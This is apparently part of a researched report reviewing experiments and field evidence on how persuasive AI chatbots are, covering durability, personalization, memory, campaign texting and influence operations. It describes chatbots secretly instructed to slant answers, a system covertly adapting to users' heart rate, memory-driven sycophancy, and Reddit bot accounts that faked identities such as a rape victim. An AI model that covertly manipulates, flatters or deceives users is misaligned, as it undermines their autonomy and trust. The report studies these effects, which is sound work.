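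The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was one of the best ways of changing opinions but the worst of eight ways of getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the methods. Opinions and actions could still be related in individual people. The researchers compared conditions, 15 in one experiment and eight in the other, and those eight produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

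Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. The AI was partly getting supporters to act, as a doorstep canvasser does on polling day. An institution can gain a good deal of power this way without changing anyone's mind.

Donations followed a similar pattern in the contest with the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. However, donating part of a small bonus and signing a petition both require little sacrifice, and neither shows that an AI could persuade someone to change their vote or make a monthly donation.

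### How long the effects last

Most of the change wears off within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect on American voters lasted that long. Hackenburg and colleagues did the longest follow-up, asking 2,782 participants from the contest with the debaters for their opinions again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

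The 1.9-point shift that remained after ten months is small, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. But the conversation lasted only about 14 minutes, and participants could hear the other side in the months that followed. The lasting shift also makes it harder to argue that people only gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since few would keep doing that for ten months.

It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. For an assistant that people use every week, this matters more than the effect of any single conversation. Suppose that a monthly conversation always moves someone by 10 points and that two thirds of the total shift wears off before the next. The shift would eventually settle at 15 points just after each conversation and 5 points just before the next. But later conversations might have less effect as the arguments become familiar, or more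 as trust grows. The total effect is also limited by how often people discuss politics with an assistant. ChatGPT users average roughly one minute of political talk a week, so 14 minutes would take about three months.

### When nobody announces the slant

The American, Canadian and Polish voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A user who asks an everyday assistant about a tax proposal gets no such warning, and the assistant's owner may have told it to favor one side. People who expect persuasion can prepare to resist it, so these experiments might underestimate how much a hidden slant could persuade people. But a slant has to be subtle to stay hidden, and users would soon notice if an assistant made 37 claims for one side.

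Experiments on hidden slant predate today's assistants. In 2022, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested a simulated voice assistant on 1,138 American voters, who asked it about two candidates in an Australian election. A single biased answer shifted voting preferences by more than 40%. Few Americans had prior opinions of those candidates, so the result is weak evidence about an election that voters have followed for months.

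Writing assistants can also shift people's opinions without arguing with them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a tool that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. The tool suggested words while people were busy with a task, and some of them came to agree with what they had written, much as Luther's followers hoped that reciting a catechism would form belief.

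Chatbots with a hidden political bias have had similar effects. Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known policies with a chatbot and then divide a city budget with its help. Some of the chatbots were secretly instructed to lean left or right. Participants who used these moved towards the chatbot's side even when it was opposed to their own party's, though those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The model was from the GPT-3.5 generation, and people are easily persuaded about little-known policies, as the Massachusetts vote suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work, including a 2024 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which ordinary chatbots shifted political views without being told to persuade.

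People may also be less guarded with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed in advance, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change it.

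Few people have loyalties to defend when the subject is exercise, and politics may provoke more argument whoever is speaking. If Tomaino's result extends to politics, though, assistants lack a check that older institutions faced. A Soviet agitator had to answer workmates who disputed what he told them about food supplies. An assistant's user may disagree without saying so and still remember the claim later.

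### Paid listeners and absent rivals

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's objection about enforced exposure applies to all of these experiments, which paid people to listen. Chen and colleagues' video shows how much this can inflate an effect. It moved opinion on immigration by 13.5 points, yet in the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite, campaign advertising barely changed votes. An answer about tuition fees is easier to change than a vote, but anyone who expects the video to have less effect outside the survey should expect the same of the chatbot.

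The discount may differ between the two, because viewers try to avoid advertisements, whereas users choose to open an assistant, though seldom to hear the case for one side. The participants in the British experiments had also volunteered, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation may react differently.

No participant in these experiments heard a reply from the other side. Lin and colleagues had AIs argue for opposing candidates, but to different people, so the study can't show what happens when one voter talks to both. Nazi broadcasts helped Hitler most visibly after his opponents had lost their newspapers, and a participant talking to a single AI is closer to that situation than to an ordinary election. The ten-month follow-up is a partial exception, because participants went back to their usual news and friends in the meantime. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 may be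 due partly to forgetting and partly to counterarguments from other people.

If every party could use an equally persuasive AI, much of the advantage might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would still have an advantage, because they decide which positions the models will argue for.

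## Experiments on adaptation: what fitting the message to the user adds

Giving a chatbot facts about the user makes it only slightly more persuasive. In the British experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. An average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so the gain was about a twentieth of that.

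Researchers tested three ways of fitting the message to the user. The simplest added the participant's starting rating to the model's prompt, along with a few sentences the participant had written to explain it. Another trained models on conversations labelled with that information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. The last gave all of this to the reward model used to choose between possible replies. No method increased persuasion by more than one point in any experiment, less than half the gain from instructing the model to supply facts.

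Everyone in this comparison talked to a chatbot that could respond to what they typed, so the result shows what a profile adds to a conversation. Someone who worries about the cost of nuclear power will probably mention it early on, and the model can address it without a profile. A leaflet writer can't respond to readers this way, so tailoring to a profile might add more in print.

### A disagreement about personal data

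A well-known smaller experiment seems to show a much bigger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents could see the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating. The odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it.

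The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a human opponent has a one-in-three chance of success, the odds are 0.5. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.906, which is a chance of about 48%.

But this comparison changes both the debater and the information. GPT-4 without the personal data also did better than humans, by an estimated 21.9%, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Dividing the two results (1.812/1.219 = 1.487) isolates the contribution of the personal data, an increase of 48.7%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this increase as statistically significant, but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a margin of error from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the personal data may have made no difference.

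The original claim is still being cited. The 81.2% is the gain specifically over a human without personal data, but a month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cited it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. It also described a "consensus" that personalization plays a decisive role.

Sample size explains much of the apparent disagreement. Salvi and colleagues compared 150 debates in which GPT-4 had facts about the person it was debating with 150 in which it didn't. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly eight points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 25. Hackenburg and colleagues, with tens of thousands of conversations, could detect an effect a twentieth as large. A gain of half a point would be well within the margin of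 error in Salvi's experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Personalization may also have had a larger effect in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't persuade people by presenting many facts. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one. Participants also had to defend an assigned side, which tended to harden their opinions in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal data. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment was too small to test them.

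Research on voters had a similar history. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues first ran three experiments with chatbots that knew participants' political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment then added a chatbot without that information and found no significant difference between the two. Yazan and colleagues raise the same problem with a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Every conversation meant to persuade was personalized, so the study can't show how much personalization contributed.

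### Short messages and wrong guesses

Tailoring has sometimes worked better in short messages. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports in its title that fitting replies to their context can help when answering harmful posts online. The evidence on charity appeals is more mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments with 1,300 Americans in total. Participants read six short posts from cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. An AI wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

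In the first experiment, Caffier and colleagues found no evidence that tailored posts raised more money than generic ones. In the second, readers gave each tailored post an average of 13.7% of their bonus and each generic post 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The AI's posts were the same in both experiments, but the human writers were new, and this time they wrote for people like themselves. The improvement may therefore be partly due to the human writers.

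In the second experiment, readers rated the AI's correctly tailored posts about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but they rated posts tailored to someone else lower, at 4.55. An assistant that infers a user's politics from scattered remarks will sometimes guess wrong, and its owner would have to weigh the lost persuasiveness against any gains from guessing right.

Advertising research is often cited in this debate but offers less evidence than one might expect. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had people choose between advertisements by an AI and by humans. When both advertisements were tailored to the reader's personality, people chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie. When both used general appeals, such as an expert's authority or a product's popularity, people chose the AI's version 59.1% of the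 time. These results don't show whether general appeals work better than tailored ones, because neither experiment compared a tailored advertisement with a generic one, and the second also used pictures. The second result does suggest that an AI can outdo human copywriters without knowing anything about the reader.

Some researchers think demographic facts are the wrong facts to use. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that a message built around someone's age or party won't be more persuasive if that person doesn't much care about either. They think personality and moral values should work better. A 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues summarize, provides some support for this. Messages that ChatGPT fitted to people's psychological profiles were rated more persuasive than generic ones, and people were more willing to pay or donate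 in response to them.

However, appealing to people's values had no detectable added effect on beliefs about election fraud. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. In every persuasive conversation, an AI responded to the particular claim the person had described. It tailored some conversations through the information it gave and others through the person's values. Both kinds reduced confidence in the claim about equally, and by more than a control conversation or a flat statement that the claim was false. Once an AI is answering someone's actual claim, appealing to their values may add little.

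Obvious tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in Britain to judge a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. After experts recommended the budget, an AI assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some participants, it said it would explain things "based on your background" and then used analogies from their work or hobbies. When its tone was neutral, this made it about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. Using praise and emojis without the analogies reduced its persuasiveness by about as much. An assistant that did both was roughly as persuasive as one that did neither.

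The analogies made each answer about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, so they may have diluted the argument. The announcement may also have looked like a sales technique. A subtler assistant could avoid both problems. Still, whatever the assistant's style, more than half of the participants who had approved the budget changed their minds after talking to it, so it could turn people against expert advice without knowing anything about them.

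### Why a profile is worth so little

Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages, and if the persuader can tell who is who. Suppose that a campaign has two messages, one about cost and one about safety, and that each moves the average person by 10 points. Half the population responds more to cost and half to safety. The right message moves a person by 10 + d points and the wrong one by 10 − d. If the campaign guesses correctly with probability p, then

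gain from tailoring = p(10 + d) + (1 − p)(10 − d) − 10 = d(2p − 1)

If d = 2 and the campaign guesses correctly 60% of the time, the gain is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Perfect guessing would raise it only to 2 points. At 50% accuracy tailoring adds nothing, and below that it does harm.

These values are invented, but under the formula, tailoring could become more valuable in two ways. Better information about users, which accumulated memory might provide, would raise p. Subjects on which people respond to very different arguments would have a larger d, but on most of the political issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used, the same facts may have impressed nearly everyone.

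The results of the contest with the debaters are consistent with this. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the AI's lead over human persuaders depended on any of 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones. Only two clearly mattered: how far people already agreed with the statement and how much they knew about the issue. One general approach therefore beat the humans across many kinds of people. Tailoring could still add something, because the researchers compared AI with humans and not one argument with another.

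### Answering people, or just telling them more

Conversation adds more to persuasion than a user profile does. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a fixed 200-word message written by an AI instead of talking to one. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 points further than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). By these figures, the message alone moved opinion about seven points. It had about two thirds of the conversations' effect in perhaps a ninth of the time, since most adults can read 200 words in about a minute and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

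The extra effect may come from responsiveness, but a conversation also contains more information and gets people to write about the subject themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, extra claims would explain the whole gap if a conversation contained 10 to 12 more of them than the fixed message. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply information, but fewer than 10 under other prompts. Extra claims could therefore explain the whole gap in some conversations, but probably not in most.

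The slowed AI in the debating contest gives a better idea of how much volume matters, because it could still answer people. Its conversations had about as many turns as the unrestricted AI's (6.4 versus 6.5), but it moved opinion by 4.2 points less, or about 30%. It wrote roughly 330 words per conversation and still moved people by nearly 10 points, compared with about seven for the 200-word message. This may mean that answering people helps, though the two experiments used different models and issues.

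*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating format from content. Participants received the same five arguments and supporting facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. In one chat, a participant didn't want to hear the usual benefits of public transport, so the chatbot switched to the money a commuter could save. People rated the chat best, and it made the subject seem more important to them.

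These were mostly measures of how the experience felt, which could be misleading. People who played the game thought they had learned less than people who read the essay, but they scored higher on a quiz the next day. The chatbot could also add questions and encouragement to the five facts, so it may have said more overall.

A cleaner test would show each participant the replies an AI had written to someone else with the same starting opinion. Both people would read the same claims, but only one would get answers to their own words. Until someone runs that experiment, the fairest reading is that the volume of material explains a large part of conversation's advantage and responsiveness some of the rest. Confessors and agitators could answer people too, so the main thing an assistant adds may be the amount of relevant material it can produce while answering.

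### Adapting to a heartbeat

People also reveal things they don't say. A canvasser can see a voter frown, but an assistant that only receives text can't. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that received physiological signals as a substitute. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the headset sent their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, which was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

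Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot with access to the signals 1.4 points more persuasive than the one without, on a seven-point scale. After they learned about it, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. Over the whole experiment, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals (uncertainty range 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

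This looks much stronger than the effect of a profile, but 24 people is a very small sample. The researchers also switched the signals and the instruction to adapt on and off together. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, so people may have responded to a more assertive style. A preliminary test suggests that the signals did affect what it wrote, though it doesn't show that the chatbot identified anyone's feelings correctly. Judges noticed emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the signals and the instruction, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone.

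Telling people about the sensing didn't make it easy to spot. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell what it was doing with them. Wei and colleagues also found no clear sign that opinions moved less after the disclosure, but the disclosure always came halfway through, so they can't separate its effect from fatigue or practice.

### Five days of memory

Accumulated memory might work differently from a profile, because people build up a history with the assistant as well as giving it facts. The best test so far is Google DeepMind's five-day trial, although it was about relationship advice, not persuasion. In it, Akbulut and colleagues compared chatbots that had either a memory or a questionnaire profile with one that had neither.

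| Outcome | All groups over five days | Memory compared with neither | Profile compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | Rose | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Finding it competent and useful | Rose | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Personal details revealed in messages | Rose | Rose faster | No clear difference |
| Willingness to follow its advice | Rose | Lower after the first day | Lower after the first day, then rose faster |
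| Accepting plausible suggestions | Measured once | Slightly more | No clear difference |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Measured once | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice | Fell, except in the profile group | No clear difference | Higher |

Participants noticed the personalization, rating both personalized chatbots as knowing them much better, but it didn't change most of what they felt or did. Repeated use mattered more, whether or not the chatbot remembered anything. However, the trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the rise with repeated use could come from answering the same questions every day.

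The lower willingness to follow advice after the first day is odd, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet. But it had the same instructions to personalize as the chatbot with a profile, which may have made it seem presumptuous. Several other differences in the table, including the faster sharing of personal details, come from exploratory comparisons. The researchers didn't correct for the number of tests they ran, so one or two of these differences may be flukes.

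The result on personal details would matter most to a persuader, if it holds up. People who reveal more give the assistant more to remember, which might lead them to reveal still more. That would gradually raise p in the formula for tailoring. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an earlier trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in which memory made people more likely to see a chatbot as a friend than as a tool, though it didn't make the chatbot more appealing. Barnes's argument about trust depends on relationships of that kind. Neither trial measured whether such relationships give the assistant any power over opinions.

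### Agreeing with everyone

Memory also lets an assistant learn what a user wants to hear. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that rent control always works, and it stores the remark. Months later she asks, in neutral words, what research has found about rent control. An assistant that slants its answer towards her stored opinion is showing memory-induced sycophancy.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models let stored memories affect answers they should not affect. They wrote 200 neutral questions and paired each with a short list of memories, including an irrelevant belief or personal trait. Another model then judged whether that belief or trait had affected the answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, at 59%, and three models failed every time. Turning memory off reduced the failures substantially.

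These figures come from a test designed to make models fail, so the 98% doesn't measure how often assistants flatter their users in ordinary conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that worked best. They also asked each question three times and counted a single bad answer as a failure. If the three answers were independent, a model that went wrong 72% of the time would fail 97.8% of the questions, because 1 − 0.28³ = 0.978. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

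The failures were also hard to fix without making memory useless. Supplying only the memories that closely matched the question cut the average sycophancy rate from 88% to 14%, but it raised the rate of failing to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose which memories to supply preserved most of their usefulness but left sycophancy almost unchanged.

To test whether flattery changes people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that supported their views, some with a neutral or challenging AI, and some with no AI. The chatbots had no memory between conversations, so any effect came from flattery alone.

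By the end, people with the flattering AI were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people as before. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most objective advice.

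These effects are small, and flattery didn't make people measurably more certain of their views than a neutral AI did, though Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single conversation with a flattering AI led people to more extreme political opinions. They also warn that, over the longer term, people may rely less on friends who would disagree with them. A loss of 0.19 points in satisfaction is weak evidence for that, but three weeks is a short time for friendships to change.

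A flattering assistant would affect a population very differently from a ministry or a church. Take two users who rate a policy at 30 and 70 out of 100. A ministry that supports the policy tries to raise both ratings. An assistant that agrees with each user might move them to 25 and 75. The average stays at 50, so a survey of average opinion would show no change, even though the two users now disagree more. A single assistant could reinforce thousands of different views this way, including ones its owner dislikes.

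Sycophancy therefore makes it harder for an owner to direct users centrally. An owner who wants everyone to support the policy needs the assistant to disagree with the user at 30, but a model that tends to agree with users may soften the message or leave it out. The owner can try to train this tendency away, but users seem to like it.

An owner could also try flattery, by having the assistant agree with people about almost everything and push them on one subject. Friends and salesmen do this, and it might work, but in the flood-budget experiment praise and emojis alone made the assistant less persuasive. People who thought the assistant was competent moved further towards its position, while those who felt more emotional trust in it moved less. But those were 12-minute sessions with an unfamiliar assistant, and goodwill built up over a year could do much more to persuade people.

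### Months of memory with a purpose

No experiment so far has tested an assistant that remembers someone for months while trying to change their mind, the combination that would matter most to a mass persuasion institution. The persuasion experiments used conversations with strangers, and the assistants in the memory trials weren't promoting a message. *MERIT* (2026) already describes a system designed to persuade the same user over several years. It keeps separate records of past discussions, how trusting and receptive the user currently is, which strategies worked, and what concessions came up in earlier negotiations.

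A proper trial would randomly assign people to assistants with and without memory, and give only some of the assistants a position to argue for. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, which might put them on their guard. If memory added two points to an assistant's effect, and opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, or fewer if they adjusted for starting opinions. Participants would also have to keep talking to the assistant for months, and in the Google DeepMind trial, about a tenth of the people who completed the first session had dropped out by the fifth day.

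## Field studies: what happens outside the experiment

The closest anyone has come to such a trial is an eight-week field experiment on 3,160 people. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned some of them to a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

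Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a binary measure of support for the policy, the hidden argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make users sit through open persuasion.

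The smaller effect, 0.034 standard deviations, may not differ from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a comparison between two of them has a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting opinions might halve that margin, but the estimate would still fall within it, so the true effect could be zero or about twice the estimate.

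A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If the policy came up with only one participant in ten, the hidden arguments would have moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as much as the open conversation did. If it came up with everyone, the arguments were weak. In ordinary use, any one policy probably comes up rarely, since the average ChatGPT user sends only about eight political messages in eight weeks, across all political topics. People in the trial may have talked about politics more or less than that.

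The timing probably favoured the open conversation too. It came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to wear off than the effect of an argument from the first week.

The average is still the more useful figure for an assistant's owner, because it includes all the users who never raise the subject. It also favours the sceptics in their dispute with Barnes, which the trial could test because people chose their own subjects for weeks while the chatbot pushed against their views. But Barnes had in mind software that people had relied on for much longer, and the participants in this trial were using a chatbot that a researcher had built.

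### Being heard and being believed

A persuader has to get people to take in a message and then accept it, two steps that the political scientist John Zaller called receiving and accepting. In the persuasion-rate formula, receiving corresponds to exposure, e, and accepting to the rate itself, f. Experiments with paid participants measure only accepting.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first measured acceptance in a survey experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants. A chat with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about five points of each effect remained five weeks later. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or a human made no difference. In a second experiment,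 on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds persuaded people at least as much as chats with a newer Claude model.

They then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot, and compared the cost with that of unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
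|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat, after an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, after a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat with a member of a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

An effect of five points means one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations, so persuading one voter costs about $74 (20 × $3.68). The advertisement's effect is a hundred times smaller because Chen and colleagues discounted it for the difference between a survey and real life. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, from a range that went up to 60%.

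They didn't discount the chats at all, as they acknowledge. Simon cites their estimates as a sign that AI persuasion has become very cheap, but the chatbots' advantage depends on this difference in treatment. If an advertisement keeps a share r of its five-point effect, then

cost per persuaded voter = $0.05/(0.05 × r) = $1/r

If the advertisement keeps 14% of its survey effect, the median expert's estimate, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. It is cheaper than even the cheapest chat as long as it keeps more than about 2% of that effect, assuming chats keep all of theirs. If chats also kept only 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Chatbots did better than a campaign video in the same group's 2026 experiments, so a newer model would lower the cost somewhat, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

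Scale was a bigger obstacle than price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (less than 1%) said at least two things to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. The survey panel had only around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes. Its members were also more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came through Meta, so results from panels may make chatbots look more effective than they are.

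A campaign has to buy each of these conversations. The owner of a popular assistant already has hundreds of millions a week and pays nothing extra to put an argument into one, but it lacks conversations on the subject it wants to argue about. People used Kalla's hidden chatbot for eight weeks, and even then there may not have been many opportunities for it to present its argument.

A short article in *Nature* makes a more general argument about exposure. As Downes (2026) relays it in *Exposure matters more than persuasiveness*, a weaker message that people see repeatedly has more influence than a stronger one they seldom see. On this view, AI may matter most because it makes messages easier to spread, and ordinary mainstream messages matter more than fake news.

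Tom Stafford, whose summary of the article Downes discusses, worries that at its worst such research treats people as "passive consumers being knocked around by persuasive forces." Downes replies that advertising and propaganda plainly work, since so much of the economy is built on them. That is a weak answer, because companies can spend heavily on things that do little. Repeated advertising also had little effect in at least one large test, the eight-month experiment that Simon and Altay cite. Exposure multiplies a message's effect on one person, so if that effect is close to zero, even a very large audience won't produce much.

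### Texting voters

In 2026, American campaigns mostly used AI for work other than talking to voters. In a March survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2026), 57% of political consultants used AI daily, but most applications were internal, such as drafting proposals and summarizing research. Republican campaigns also polled simulated voters and used them to predict how real voters would react to an advertisement, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

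A growing number of campaigns let AI hold text-message conversations with voters before the November midterm elections. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). The software works from material the campaign has approved, records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* explains that a person nearly always writes the opening text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers.

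Few voters reply to political texts from AI chatbots. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April, a group called Defend Our Courts, acting on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that 1.7% replied in one midterm campaign, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

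A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that its reply rate was higher, at 5% to 10%, and that 10% to 20% of the people who replied exchanged ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. All these figures come from people who sent the texts or sold the service and had little reason to understate them. By comparison, the canvassers in New Haven in 1998 spoke to 27.9% of the people they tried to visit.

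Even a very persuasive chatbot could win few votes with an audience this small. If the Wisconsin chatbot had converted 15% of those who replied, which is near the top of the usual range of persuasion rates, it would have gained about 1,500 votes. Taylor won by a wide margin, but her victory doesn't show whether the chatbot helped.

Text messaging may be part of the problem. One voter in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes received five political texts a day and had no idea who sent them. Jessica Alter, who runs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that reviving channels people already hate was not the best use of AI. But Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, expects the difficulty to extend beyond texting. He told The Spokesman-Review that it will be very hard to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots at all outside experiments.

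Some voters start the conversation themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor and couldn't decide how to vote in the open primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman. No campaign had to pay for that conversation, and the voter wanted an answer. An assistant's owner has this kind of access to voters, unlike a campaign that texts strangers. Voters who ask which candidate to choose are also likely to be undecided, and so easier to persuade than the people in Kalla's study, whose chatbot argued against their settled views.

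### Fake accounts and a willing audience

Foreign influence operations have also struggled to find an audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT, including some run from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that start it. Nobody else was replying to many of the operators' posts, so they had ChatGPT write the replies.

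The scale measures spread, so a low score shows that the operators failed to reach many people. It doesn't show how those people would have responded to the posts. The operators also used ChatGPT mainly as a writing tool, and a fake post by an unknown account has little in common with a reply from an assistant that someone has chosen to consult. Those five cases date from 2024, and later operations have had better models.

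An abandoned experiment on Reddit had a different result. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts were better at changing people's minds than about 98% of real users. The accounts used GPT-4o, which is far from the strongest model now available.

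The accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the tactics such accounts used. Invented experience may explain some of their success, in which case the result is weaker evidence of AI's skill at argument. The forum's members were also an unusual audience because they had asked to hear the other side, so the researchers did not have to win their attention. Under that condition, and outside a laboratory, AI did very well compared with people.

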